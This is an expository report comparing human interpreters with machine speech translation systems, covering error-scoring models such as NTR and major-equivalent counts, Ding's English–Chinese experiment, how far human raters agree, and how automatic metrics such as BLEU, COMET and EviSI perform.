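The French versions of the second speech tied at 99.3%, although the interpreter lost 3.5 points and the machine translation lost 4.25. The machine's text must have been longer, which offset its larger deduction. Over all 12 pairs, the respeaking route lost 102 points, 18% more than the 86.25 the interpreters lost, but the average percentages barely differ.

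The conditions somewhat favoured the respeaking route. The researchers used only the best of four respeakers' transcripts, and the translation program worked offline, without having to keep up with a speaker. The evaluators also knew which version they were scoring, which could have raised or lowered their scores. All 24 versions scored 98% or more, but Korybski and colleagues pointed out that nobody had validated that threshold for translated speech. Their result reflects what was possible in 2022 and does not indicate how current systems would compare.

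Scoring was also slow. Training, matching the texts and evaluating them took about 120 person-hours, or nearly 50 minutes of work for each minute of translated speech. *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) lists the time and expertise that the NTR model requires among its main drawbacks, and adds that evaluators' judgements still vary after training.

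### What an average hides

The 98% threshold allows two points of deductions per 100 words, enough for one critical error every 50 words. A translation running at 120 words a minute could therefore contain more than two false but plausible statements a minute and still count as acceptable.

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker introduced the model with a worked example that comes close to this limit. A master's student respoke a passage from the film *The Shawshank Redemption* into Spanish. The narrator says that a postcard arrived not long after the warden "deprived us of his company", but the subtitles read "not long after you left". This is a critical error because viewers would believe that someone else had gone. The subtitles also omitted a sentence and contained two minor errors. They still scored 98.8% over 162 words, or seven out of ten, and the written assessment described their quality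 as good.

One critical error barely changes the score of a long speech. An hour of translation at 120 words a minute has 7,200 words, so a critical error lowers the score by about 0.014 percentage points. MQM averages have the same weakness. The major-equivalent count avoids this problem because it is not an average, but it has no separate grade for critical errors, so a disastrous sentence counts the same as five minor errors.

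NTR also deducts little for lost sentences. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker describe subtitles for a recipe with nine ingredients. Leaving out three of the ingredients loses 0.75 points, but leaving out the whole sentence loses only 0.5, which they justify on the grounds that viewers who miss the whole sentence cannot cook the wrong dish. This makes sense for one sentence, but it gives odd results when a system loses many. If a speech had 100 sentences that each needed 15 words in translation, a system that translated 63 perfectly and never delivered the other 37 would lose 18.5 points from 945 words and score just over 98%. An evaluator would notice the gap and could fail the translation in the written assessment, but a customer who sees only the percentage would not know about it.

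Scores close to 100% also make large differences look small. *From Captions to Translations* (McLaughlin, Farenga and Parnell) uses the NTR model to ask whether automatic live translation will improve as quickly as same-language captioning, whose scores rose from 97–97.5% in 2021 to 98.5–99%. The gain is only about one and a half points, but it means that captions lost roughly half as many points per 100 words as before. In the court simulations, the machine scored 93.6% for simultaneous interpreting into Romanian, compared with 97.9–98.2% for conference interpreters in another study with different speeches. The gap is less than five points, but the machine's deductions per 100 words were about three times as high.

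WHO's graders avoided the problem of averages by failing any interpretation with even one error that posed a reputational risk. Such a rule suits a meeting where one wrong sentence could cause a diplomatic incident. But it gets stricter as the speech gets longer. A system that makes one such error every two hours will pass most three-minute tests and fail almost every full-day conference. The rule also cannot rank systems that all fail.

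Publishing the number of critical errors per hour next to the overall score would solve both problems, since the rate doesn't depend on the length of the test and still separates bad systems from worse ones. Omissions and substitutions should have separate totals because Ding's count, as she notes, measures how much meaning is lost but not the kind of loss. An organiser can then set a limit to suit the event. One critical error an hour might be acceptable on a museum tour but would not be in a briefing on drug doses.

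## Interpreters and machines on the same speeches

WHO's test of Wordly did not include human interpretations, so it could not show how far the system was behind a professional interpreter. Measuring that gap requires people and machines to translate the same recordings. A few researchers have tried this since 2021, mostly on a small scale. The most detailed comparison, by Ding, tested systems as they were in February 2026.

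### An early comparison, into Italian

Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021), in *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective*, used extracts of about two minutes from five English talks given at Italian festivals. A different professional had interpreted each talk live into Italian. The researchers ran the same recordings through Microsoft's Azure Speech Translation, a cascade system that produced text. Six raters with a background in interpreting and translation graded transcripts of both versions on six-point scales.

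The raters first judged how clear the Italian was, without looking at the original. The interpreters scored 84.8% and the machine 73.5%. The raters then compared each version with the English to judge how much of the content it conveyed, and the machine scored slightly higher, at 74.6% against 72.8%.

A lead of less than two points is too small to rely on, because the raters often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was 0.607 on the interpreters' content and only 0.442 on their clarity.

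One passage suggests why. A speaker said that "we've not spent enough energy, time, and money" on protecting healthcare workers. The machine kept all three nouns, while the interpreter said, "We really have to do more." A rater could penalize the interpreter's version for losing detail or accept it as a good summary.

The interpreters and the machine also both made serious mistakes. In the Bitcoin talk, the machine translated "ICOs" (initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling a new cryptocurrency) as "frozen devotees". In another talk, an interpreter translated "overestimating" as "underestimating". An Italian listener would have dismissed "frozen devotees" as a mistake, but the interpreter's sentence was fluent, and the raters gave it a median of five out of six for clarity.

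### Ding's experiment

Fantinuoli and Prandi had only one interpreter per talk, so they could not tell whether the machine was strong or the interpreter was performing below their usual standard for two minutes. Ding had 26 people interpret every passage from English into Chinese, their first language. Fourteen were professionals with three to 20 years' experience, and 12 were advanced students at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey.

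Ding used two recordings about artificial intelligence. One was a speech that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read out in October 2023. The other was an interview that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Both ran 10% slower than the originals, at about 140 words a minute for Sunak and 170 for Amodei. Ding took two consecutive passages of roughly seven minutes from each.

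The interpreters worked over Zoom in the week of 9 February 2026. They learned the topic when they arrived and received no documents. Ding was also studying whether live captions help interpreters, so on each passage half of them could see an English transcript.

On 26 and 27 February, Ding played the same recordings to Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. She chose products that were well known in the English–Chinese market, open to any user, and able to show the English transcript beside the Chinese translation, which ruled out Google's captions, OpenAI's tools for developers, and Wordly. She ran each product once on each passage and kept the final on-screen text. She refers to the products as Systems A to E, in random order, because she did not want to rank brands.

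Ding and another conference interpreter scored every version together, using the major-equivalent error count, which treats each minor error as a fifth of a major one. They removed the systems' names and mixed the five machine versions of each passage with transcripts of five human versions. They had already scored the human versions from audio, so this round also tested whether reading a transcript changed the scores, and the totals stayed close.

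### The speech and the interview

The table gives the major-equivalent error counts, where lower is better. The figures in brackets are the number of interpreters, out of 26, that each system beat.

| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, average | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students, average | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
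| System B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| System E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| System C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| System D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| System A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

On the prepared speech, System B beat most of the interpreters. Many of them were students, but it also beat 10 of the 14 professionals on the first part and nine on the second. Only six people, all professionals, had a better average than System B over the whole speech.

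On the interview, System B beat only one professional on each part. System E did better on the second part, where it beat ten interpreters, two of them professionals.

System B made about twice as many major-equivalent errors on the Amodei interview as on the Sunak speech, while the professional interpreters made fewer on the interview, even though Amodei spoke faster. Unscripted talk gives interpreters time to catch up, but its repetitions and fillers seem to have led to more errors by the better machines. Systems A and D did better on the interview, but they had been so far behind on the speech that they still did worse than every interpreter.

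On the second part of the speech, System A made five times as many major-equivalent errors as System B, so an average across the machines would not describe either one accurately. Ding concentrates on the strongest systems because customers would choose those and could run as many copies as they needed. Her argument assumes that customers know which system is strongest, but her table shows that this can depend on the kind of speech.

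The interpreters also varied widely, with the professionals' averages over the whole speech ranging from 5.2 to 21.5. Anyone who claims that a machine has reached human level should therefore say which humans they mean. Ding gives the example of Cheng and colleagues, who reported human parity for an English–Chinese system in 2024. They took their human level from a threshold in earlier research and had no interpreters work on the same speeches.

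### People omit and machines distort

Ding's raters recorded the type of each error as well as its severity. The next table compares versions with similar totals. For the second part of the speech, it compares System B with the eight best interpreters. For the first part of the interview, it compares the three best systems with the four interpreters whose scores were closest to theirs.

| Average errors per version | Speech: System B | Speech: best eight interpreters | Interview: best three systems | Interview: four closest interpreters |
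|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major distortions | 4 | 1.25 | 11 | 5.75 |
| Major omissions | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Minor shifts of meaning | 9 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Minor omissions | 0 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| Dropped list items | 0 | 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Major-equivalent error count | 7.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

Sunak's rhetoric explains some of the difference. At one point he listed the growth, the jobs and the change that AI could bring, each in its own short phrase. Interpreters under pressure often dropped one of the three, whereas the strongest machines generally kept them all. Such lists are easy to translate, but interpreters have trouble remembering them while listening to the next sentence.

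Strong interpreters mostly dropped details, as Korpal and Pym describe, while weak interpreters failed to choose what to leave out. On the second part of the speech, the eight best made about ten minor omissions each and lost 1.5 key messages, and the eight weakest made about 19 and lost nine.

In *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, Ioannidis (2026) found a similar contrast for English and Greek. The study covered three speeches to the European Parliament on 24 November 2025, about 17 minutes in total. It compared the official Greek interpretation with a translation by DeepL's text translator, which worked from uncorrected automatic transcripts. By a simple count, the interpretation had 49 errors and DeepL's version had 28.

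The types of error were very different. Omissions were 31 of the interpretation's errors and none of DeepL's. DeepL had ten mistranslations or shifts of meaning, five terminology errors and two cohesion errors. It also had 11 errors of what Ioannidis calls pragmatic appropriateness, meaning wording that does not suit the speaker or the occasion. For example, DeepL used the masculine form of "proud" for a woman who was "proud to present this report".

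The interpretation had four serious errors and DeepL's translation had three. The interpreter's were mostly omissions that lost information. One of DeepL's errors turned the Court of Justice of the European Union into the "General Audit Office", because the speech recogniser had got the court's name wrong. DeepL also translated "the rule of law" as "good governance", which changes the legal argument in a speech about whether Hungary had breached EU values.

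DeepL had no omissions partly because of the coding rules. When a speaker complained of a "dizzying array" of violations, DeepL dropped "dizzying", but Ioannidis counted such lost force as a shift in meaning or a failure of tone rather than as an omission. The interpreter's livelier rewordings counted as good strategy. These rules affect the size of the contrast more than its direction. Even if all 11 of DeepL's pragmatic errors were recoded as omissions, the interpretation would still have nearly three times as many.

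Pan and Seeber (2026) compared four machine systems with professional interpreters in five target languages. According to Ding's description of the study, the material consisted of re-enacted conference scenes. The researchers used automatic metrics they had calibrated on experts' ratings of the human versions. By these metrics, the machines typically covered more of the source than the interpreters did.

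This agrees with the other studies on omissions, but it cannot show which version was better. Pan and Seeber caution that their coverage measure may count an interpreter's condensed sentence as missing content. Experts did not rate the machine versions, and a metric calibrated on human versions may often miss mistakes that interpreters seldom make.

Other automatic metrics have related problems. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and COMET is a trained model that predicts human ratings. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviSI* that both may fail to consistently distinguish a faithful rewording from a change of meaning. Ding cites similar evidence that the metric MetricX gave lower scores to versions that summarised more.

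Interpreters also distort, though less than machines do. On the first part of Ding's interview, the 26 interpreters averaged four major distortions and three major omissions each, while the five machines averaged 12.8 major distortions and 0.8 major omissions. "People omit and machines distort" is therefore a comparison, and what an interpreter says may still be wrong.

The difference matters because a listener who hears a false sentence may believe it, with no warning that it is wrong, while one who misses an item in a list only lacks that item. Ding infers this from the types of error and did not test what listeners understood.

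### Where the machines' major errors began

After the scoring, Ding and her colleague learned which system had produced each version and went back through the machines' major errors. They compared the incorrect Chinese with the English transcript on the screen. If the Chinese reflected a mistake in the transcript, such as a misheard word or a misplaced sentence break, they attributed the error to speech recognition.

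In the second part of the speech, speech recognition mistakes caused between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors. Elsewhere in the speech, Sunak said that the country needed "the raw computing power". System E transcribed "raw" as "rule" and produced Chinese that means something like "computing power with rules". System B transcribed it as "real", which is also wrong but distorts the meaning less.

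On the first part of the interview, recognition still caused 94.4% of System D's major errors and 83.3% of System A's. It caused 27.3% of System C's and 18.2% of System B's, the strongest systems.

Speech recognition caused four of System B's five major errors on the speech, but only two of its 11 on the interview. Major errors from other causes rose from one to nine. Perfect speech recognition might have prevented most of the major errors on the speech, but it would have left most of those on the interview.

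The meaning of Amodei's remarks depended heavily on what he had just said. After describing how AI models became more capable every few months, he said, "that march has just been constant". Four of the five systems translated "march" as the month, and one translation said that March had been very stable. No interpreter made this mistake, because anyone following the argument knew that he meant the march of progress. The error lay in choosing the word's meaning, not in recognising the word.

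The interview also had two speakers, and none of the systems' translations showed who was talking. When Amodei thanked the interviewer for having him, the interviewer replied, "Not at all." System B joined the two remarks and produced Chinese that means "Thank you for not making me attend in person".

Errors like this one are hard to assign to a single step. Ding's rule counts a misplaced sentence break as a recognition error, although the system may have recognized every word correctly. The percentages are also based on small numbers, and the raters could see only what appeared on the screen. Doubao's underlying model may translate directly from speech, in which case the displayed transcript would not be the text it translated. The weakest systems' transcripts were often so poor that nobody can tell how well the translation step would have worked with accurate ones.

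Ioannidis attributed only two of DeepL's 28 errors (about 7%) to speech recognition. This share is not directly comparable with Ding's because it includes minor errors as well as major ones, and because the recogniser was transcribing clear recordings of parliamentary speeches.

### The quality of the Chinese

Ding's raters also gave each version a mark out of 100 for the quality of its Chinese. The professionals averaged 71 on the speech and 74 on the interview, and the students averaged 65 on both. System E, the best machine on this measure, scored 67.5 on the speech and 57.5 on the interview. It outscored 11 of the 26 interpreters on each part of the speech. On the interview, no system outscored any interpreter, though System E tied with seven on the first part.

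The machines lost marks on the interview partly because they copied the speakers' hesitations. When one speaker used several fillers and then said "we probably, probably agreed with the vast, vast majority of it", System E reproduced most of the fillers and repetitions in Chinese. An interpreter would normally remove them without thinking. System D copied fewer hesitations than the others, so software can probably learn to filter them out.

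But fluent output can still make no sense. Sunak said that Google's Sycamore quantum computer could solve in 200 seconds a problem that would take the fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. System D rendered this, in Ding's translation, as "think about how Google became a towering tree", followed by a statement that the world had been spinning for 10,000 years. The professionals' lead in clear language was more consistent than their lead in meaning, and it fits what Fantinuoli and Prandi found five years earlier.

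### How fair the comparisons were

Each study gave one side an advantage, and the direction of the advantage affects how much weight the result can bear.

DeepL had a large advantage in Ioannidis's study because it could read each whole sentence before translating it, while the interpreter was listening to one sentence and speaking another. Ioannidis acknowledges this and treats DeepL as a best case for the translation step of a cascade. Ding lists two earlier studies, by Lee and Cha in 2023 and by Liu and Liang in 2024, that also used text translation in place of a live system. Such studies can identify the errors a translation program makes, but they cannot establish that it matches an interpreter at work.

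Ding gave people and machines the same audio, which is a fairer test, but her interpreters lacked the preparation they would usually have. An organiser who has the text of a prime minister's speech can send it to the booth, and most interpreters in Chmiel's survey use even their off-microphone time to prepare late documents. An interpreter who had seen Sunak's text would have known that "Sycamore" was coming. The machines had no glossaries either, but the lack of preparation probably hurt the interpreters more on the speech than on the interview, which had no text to send in advance. System B's lead over most of the professionals on the speech may therefore be larger than it would be at a real event.

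The live captions helped the interpreters somewhat, but unevenly. On the first part of the speech, System B beat all 13 interpreters who worked without captions but only nine of the 13 who had them. On the second part of the interview, it beat one interpreter without captions and five with them. These groups are too small to show how much captions help, but the overall pattern did not depend on captions. In both groups, System B beat most interpreters on the speech and fewer than half on the interview.

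Sunak's delivery probably also favoured the machines. Both of Ding's speakers were native speakers with standard accents, and neither recording had many technical terms. WHO's test showed that a system can perform much worse when the speaker has a strong accent. But Ding left out several prominent systems, so a better system may have been available in February 2026.

The most serious weakness of Ding's design is that each kind of speech came from a single recording. Sunak and Amodei differed in speed and vocabulary as well as in whether they had a script, and only the interview had two people talking. The two passages from each recording are not independent tests. The human scores are fairly solid because they come from twenty-six interpreters, but one interview cannot represent all unscripted speech. Ding also did not repeat the machine runs, so chance could have raised or lowered a system's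 score.

All of these comparisons judged only the words. Fantinuoli and Prandi noted that a transcript removes the intonation and pauses that interpreters use to make their meaning clear. Ding found that scoring from transcripts barely changed the interpreters' totals, so losing these cues probably did them little harm in her study. It is less clear how the machines would have scored if their speech had been judged. Only two of her five products could speak their translations, and Xue and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Japanese characters in one system's speech differed from its text.

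The scores also left out delay and the rewriting of captions. An interpreter who falls behind has to drop something and loses points for it, while a machine that delivers every word ten seconds late loses none. These gaps in the scoring favour the machines in every study described here. Fantinuoli calls the result an "accuracy illusion", in which a system looks accurate on paper but fails to support a real conversation.

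Finally, people trained in interpreting did most of the judging, and they might favour their colleagues. Ioannidis annotated both versions alone, without any reported blinding. Ding was both investigator and rater, and she and the other rater knew some of the interpreters personally. She also concedes that the raters could probably recognise weak machine output, especially in the interview, which could have widened the gap there.

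Such a bias would work against the machines, so it cannot explain why System B did so well on the speech, or why Ioannidis found one more serious error in the interpretation than in DeepL's version. It could have exaggerated the machines' failure on the interview. But for System B to match the average professional on the first part, almost half of its 14.4 major-equivalent errors would have to be discounted. Many of those errors, such as the one involving the month of March, are obvious to anyone who knows both languages.

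### Which results hold up

The best-supported result is that interpreters omit more and machines distort more. It appears in English–Chinese and English–Greek, and in live systems and text translation. Fantinuoli and Prandi saw signs of it in English–Italian in 2021. The raters followed different rules, and no single flaw in the studies could explain the result everywhere. Its main limit is lag. A system that falls too far behind can omit whole sentences at the end of a speech, as Wordly did, and tests that use the final text of a short recording will seldom show this.

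There is also good evidence that, by February 2026, the best publicly available systems could convey the meaning of a clearly read English speech into Chinese about as well as many professionals working without preparation. This may not hold for other languages, and it does not hold for every available system, since two of the five that Ding tested did worse than every student.

The machines' weakness in conversation is probably real, but its extent is uncertain. In the Warsaw experiment, where the systems made almost five times as many errors as the professionals, Korybski and colleagues had told the lecturer not to read from a script, and the audience asked questions freely. That result fits Ding's interview. Fantinuoli and Prandi's study fits less well, because four of their five speakers were improvising and the machine still conveyed about as much content as the interpreters. Their study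 is the weaker evidence, though, because the raters disagreed and the extracts were brief. A proper test would record several speakers, each with and without a script.

Total error counts are a poor basis for ranking people against machines. Ioannidis reports 49 errors for human interpreting and 28 for the machine, which would make the machine the clear winner, but the serious errors were four against three. With so few serious errors and a single annotator, even that comparison shows only that the two were in the same range for serious errors.

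All of these results describe systems as they were when tested. Korybski and colleagues insist that any comparison give the test date, because a system's performance can change within months. Google's Gemini 4 Live Translate and DeepL's Aure v2 came out after Ding's tests, and none of these studies covers them. Her error types suggest what to examine first in newer systems. Better speech recognition should help most with scripted speeches, while translating conversation better depends on following the argument and keeping track of who is speaking. Conversation is also the larger part of the job for many interpreters. Nine of Ding's 14 professionals said that most of the speech they interpret is unscripted, and only one said that most of it is prepared.

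## How well people and programs find errors

Comparisons of interpreters and machines depend on the people who mark the errors. Ioannidis marked them alone, and Ding worked with one colleague. Even with a transcript and plenty of time, raters can overlook an error or report one that is not there. Making these mistakes more often for one side skews the comparison.

### Gile's experiments with assessors

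In a classroom experiment published in 1995, Gile asked students to judge a consecutive interpretation. A speaker talked for nearly two minutes, and about a minute later the interpreter gave a version lasting a minute and a half. The students understood both languages very well, yet they missed errors, including some that they agreed were flagrant once someone pointed them out. Some people in the room, including the speaker, also reported errors that the transcript shows the interpreter never made.

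Gile thinks listeners probably miss errors because their memory is limited. They lose the exact wording of a sentence after about a second and keep only its general meaning, so they often overlook small changes. Because the original and the translation overlap in simultaneous interpreting, Gile thinks listeners can compare only very short samples, and lose track of what the speaker says while comparing them.

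His larger experiment, published in 1999, removed most of this pressure. Gile took the first three minutes of a speech at UNESCO by the charity founder Christina Noble, and the French version produced at the meeting by an interpreter with over 15 years' experience. Over about two years, he collected judgements from 96 people. Half read transcripts of both versions and underlined what they considered errors or omissions in the French. The rest heard the French one sentence at a time and marked a transcript of the English. Gile read the French aloud himself to keep the interpreter anonymous. Most of the assessors also rated how faithful the whole version was, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

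| Assessors | Number | Method | Average errors reported | Range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreters | 28 | Read | 6.9 | 0–33 | 3.9 (15 people) |
| Translation teachers | 8 | Read | 7.1 | 2–15 | Not asked |
| Doctoral students | 12 | Read | 9.3 | 1–17 | 3.5 |
| Professional interpreters | 18 | Listened | 2.9 | 0–7 | 4.3 |
| Translation and interpreting students | 26 | Listened | 4.3 | 1–12 | 4.2 |
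| Other scholars | 4 | Listened | 4.5 | 0–12 | 4.5 |

Readers reported more errors than listeners. Two of the professional interpreters who read the transcripts marked 24 and 33 passages, which accounts for part of the gap, but without them the readers' average would still be 5.2. The readers and listeners were different people, which weakens the comparison. The listeners also judged the version in a workshop with Gile in front of them, and some may have held back criticism out of politeness, even though he told them that the words were not his.

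The assessors also disagreed about which passages were wrong. Noble hoped that oil companies would give something back to "the countries" they take oil from, which the interpreter changed to "those" in French. Only 21% of the interpreters who read the transcripts marked the change. At that rate, there is about a 38% chance that at least one of two interpreters working separately would mark it, and it would take ten to raise the chance to 90%. By contrast, 55% of the other readers, but none of the listeners, marked the harmless "Bien" ("Well") with which the interpreter began.

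An assessor may notice a problem in a passage and still leave it unmarked. Some of the interpreters told Gile they had accepted certain changes because the meaning was clear from the context. Others underlined a phrase, then removed the mark because they decided the problem was one of style.

The number of errors people reported was also a poor guide to their overall rating. Readers who found no errors gave the version 4 out of 5, and so did one who found 15. One listener reported 12 errors and gave it the top mark, while an interpreter who found three rated it 3.

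Gile's interpretation contained no flagrant errors, and he gave the assessors no definition of an error, so his results apply mainly to small departures from the original, where disagreement is least surprising. In his Kodak experiment, the interpreters he consulted confirmed every flagrant error, but Gile had already identified the errors for them. The students in his classroom showed that recognising a flagrant error when someone points it out is much easier than finding it. He concluded that comparing interpretations is risky with only one or two assessors who lack precise, tested criteria.

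### Agreement after training

Ratings of whole passages can vary even more. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) asked nine professional interpreters and nine other bilingual people to judge 12 English speeches, each interpreted into Spanish once by a professional and once by a machine. The evaluators rated accuracy on a six-point scale without knowing which version was which. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.096, barely above chance. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, so it understates how close the ratings were. Even so, one person's rating would be a weak basis for choosing between two versions.

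Training helps evaluators agree on errors. To test ChatGPT, Korybski and colleagues first needed a reliable list of human-marked errors. They hired two evaluators with degrees in applied linguistics and some interpreter training, and a conference interpreter taught them the NTR model for six hours. The evaluators then worked separately. In a random sample of 100 sentences, one evaluator found 90% of the errors that the other had marked, and 82% of the first evaluator's marks matched the other's. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.86. This is far better than the agreement among Gile's assessors, though the speeches were short and covered everyday topics such as hobbies. The evaluators later settled their differences with the interpreter, but ChatGPT still found some errors that all three had missed.

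Ding and her fellow rater each had over 15 years' experience of interpreting and teaching. They practised on sample performances until they agreed on the definitions, then separately scored five human interpretations. Ding reports an intraclass correlation between their scores of 0.970 for meaning and 0.926 for the quality of the Chinese. This correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances rather than from differences between raters.

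These figures are uncertain, even though they look excellent, because they come from only five interpretations. The 95% confidence interval for meaning is 0.741 to 0.997, which is moderate to excellent agreement by the guideline Ding cites. For language, it is 0.270 to 0.992, which is poor to excellent. The guideline recommends at least 30 samples and three raters.

The agreement figure for meaning is high enough to support conclusions about large gaps, such as the difference between a professional with 5 major-equivalent errors and one with 20. It is not high enough to rank the three best machines on the first part of the interview, because their counts were within 1.2 of one another. The figure also measures agreement only on totals, so two raters could both arrive at 10 after marking different errors.

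All five interpretations in this check were by people, so Ding has no equivalent figure for machine output. After the check, the two raters scored jointly, which can catch errors that one person would miss but leaves no record of how often they disagreed. Her main finding about types of error is fairly safe, because the difference between people and machines was too large for a few disputed labels to reverse.

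The 2022 respeaking study showed that careful marking is slow. Fantinuoli and Prandi found that even rating short passages on a simple scale took long enough to discourage larger studies. This is why automatic scoring programs are attractive.

### BLEU and COMET

*What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) traces automatic metrics to US Defense Department research in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to avoid the cost and subjectivity of human evaluation, and developers wanted to know quickly whether a change had improved a system.

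BLEU is the best-known metric. It calculates what share of a translation's words, and of its short runs of words, also appear in the reference translation, and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. A simplified version that uses only single words and pairs of words is

score = length penalty × √(share of words matched × share of pairs matched)

The penalty is 1 when the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r ÷ c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the translation.

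The health official's 24-word sentence about maternal mortality can serve as the reference. Suppose an interpreter says "better local care" instead of listing the three causes (midwives, clinics and ambulances), but keeps everything else. The machine keeps every detail but says "fell to about 70 per cent" instead of "fell by".

| | Interpreter | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Words matched | 16 of 19 | 23 of 24 |
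| Pairs matched | 15 of 18 | 21 of 23 |
| Length penalty | 0.77 | 1 |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The interpreter, who gives the right figure, would serve most audiences better, but the machine scores much higher. The interpreter loses points twice, because "better local care" matches nothing in the reference and because the sentence is short. The machine loses one word and two word pairs for the wrong "to". A reference made from an interpretation would contain more condensed wording, and Korybski and colleagues cite research in which BLEU scores changed considerably when the reference was an interpretation instead of a written translation.

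COMET converts the original, the translation and usually a reference into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and predicts a rating from them. Because it doesn't depend on matching words, it can accept "physician" where the reference has "doctor". A version called COMETKiwi works without a reference. But both models learned mostly from ratings of written translations, in which a missing detail is normally a fault.

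In *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation* (Wein, I and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Google and Georgetown University suspected that translation metrics would mishandle techniques that good interpreters use, such as summarising. Ding reports that MetricX did mark down summaries, though the researchers think summaries that preserve the meaning should lose no marks. They then adapted a model to interpreting through further training, and its scores correlated better with human judgements than those of the leading translation metrics. So at least part of the problem comes from what a metric has learned, and developers can reduce it.

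Similar metrics can also work directly on sound. In *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting*, Wang and Wang (2025) tested BLASER, which compares the source speech with the spoken interpretation without transcribing either. They used 12 recordings of students interpreting the same kind of 12-minute speech from English into Mandarin. BLASER's scores correlated at about 0.63 with two teachers' marks, compared with about 0.5 for COMET. Scoring the audio directly is useful for machine interpreters whose voice does not match their text, as happened with Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 in Japanese. But with only 12 recordings, BLASER's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Wang and Wang also had to cut the recordings into one-minute pieces, which sometimes split a sentence or separated it from its translation.

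### EviSI, step by step

EviSI, released by Yan and colleagues at Huawei in September 2026, uses a language model to look for errors and a fixed formula to turn them into a score. It combines MQM, the error scheme from written translation, with criteria that professional interpreters helped develop. It evaluates the complete text after the speech has finished.

Before the model sees any system's output, it divides the source text into segments and lists two kinds of evidence. "Anchors" are names, terms, quantities and times. "Events" are statements, together with who took part and under what conditions. Each item gets an importance rating from 1 to 3. EviSI then uses the same list to evaluate every system. A reference translation helps to match the texts, but EviSI judges correctness against the source.

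Next, the model matches each output to the source segments without judging it, then runs four checks. The Anchor and Event checks go through the list, accepting paraphrases and clear pronouns. The Logic check looks for errors such as swapped roles or a lost negative, and the Fluency check covers the language itself. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a system mistranslated "math research", and both the Anchor and Event checks reported it. A later step removed the duplicate, so the system lost points only once.

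The score starts at 100, and the program subtracts a set amount for each remaining error.

| Check | Points deducted per error |
|---|---|
| Anchor | 4 × importance × loss |
| Event | 5 × importance × loss |
| Logic | 8 for wrong roles or truth conditions, 6 for wrong relations, 5 for wrong modifiers |
| Fluency | From 2 for punctuation to 6 for an incomplete expression |

An item's loss is 0 if the output contains an equivalent version of it, 0.5 if the version is partial, 0.8 if the item is missing and 1 if the output contradicts it.

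For the health official's sentence, the model could list the 70 per cent fall as an Event with an importance of 3. The machine's "fell to" would contradict it and lose 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 points, for a score of 85. If the model treated the three causes as one Event with an importance of 1, the interpreter's "better local care" would be a partial match and lose 2.5 points. If it listed the midwives, clinics and ambulances as three separate Anchors and judged all of them missing, the interpreter would lose 3 × 4 × 0.8 = 9.6 points. The interpreter would score higher than the machine either way, unlike under BLEU, but would lose almost four times as many points when the model listed the causes separately.

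EviSI's formula penalizes a missing fact almost as heavily as a false one. A system loses 12 points for leaving out an important Event and 15 for getting it wrong. The NTR model, by contrast, deducts twice as much for a false but plausible statement as for a lost idea unit. EviSI scores would therefore only partly reflect the main difference Ding found between people and machines. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so scores are comparable only between versions of the same recording.

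### How well EviSI matches human judges

Yan and colleagues tested EviSI on six commercial speech-to-speech systems, using nine collections of recordings in English and Chinese. Experienced interpreters had already scored all 2,034 outputs. The six systems form 15 pairs, and the table shows for how many of these each metric's ranking matched the interpreters' ranking. Random guessing would match about seven or eight. The last two columns give each metric's correlation with human scores for single outputs.

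| Metric | Pairs right, English to Chinese | Pairs right, Chinese to English | Single outputs, English to Chinese | Single outputs, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviSI | 15 | 11 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 12 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| COMETKiwi | 9 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| COMET (2022) | 9 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| COMET (2020) | 9 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

For English to Chinese, EviSI ranked all the systems in the same order as the interpreters did. For Chinese to English, it did no better than BLEU, the crudest metric tested, when all the recordings were pooled. Its advantage there appears only in the average across the separate collections. In one collection, it ranked only seven of the 15 pairs of systems correctly, while the 2020 version of COMET ranked 13 correctly.

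EviSI is much less reliable for a single output. A correlation of 0.44 means that its scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the interpreters' scores. Yan and colleagues found no clear evidence that it was better than COMETKiwi at scoring single outputs. Random scoring mistakes tend to cancel out over 194 recordings, as they did for English to Chinese, but not in a single meeting. One EviSI score is therefore not a reliable way for an organiser to judge whether a session went well.

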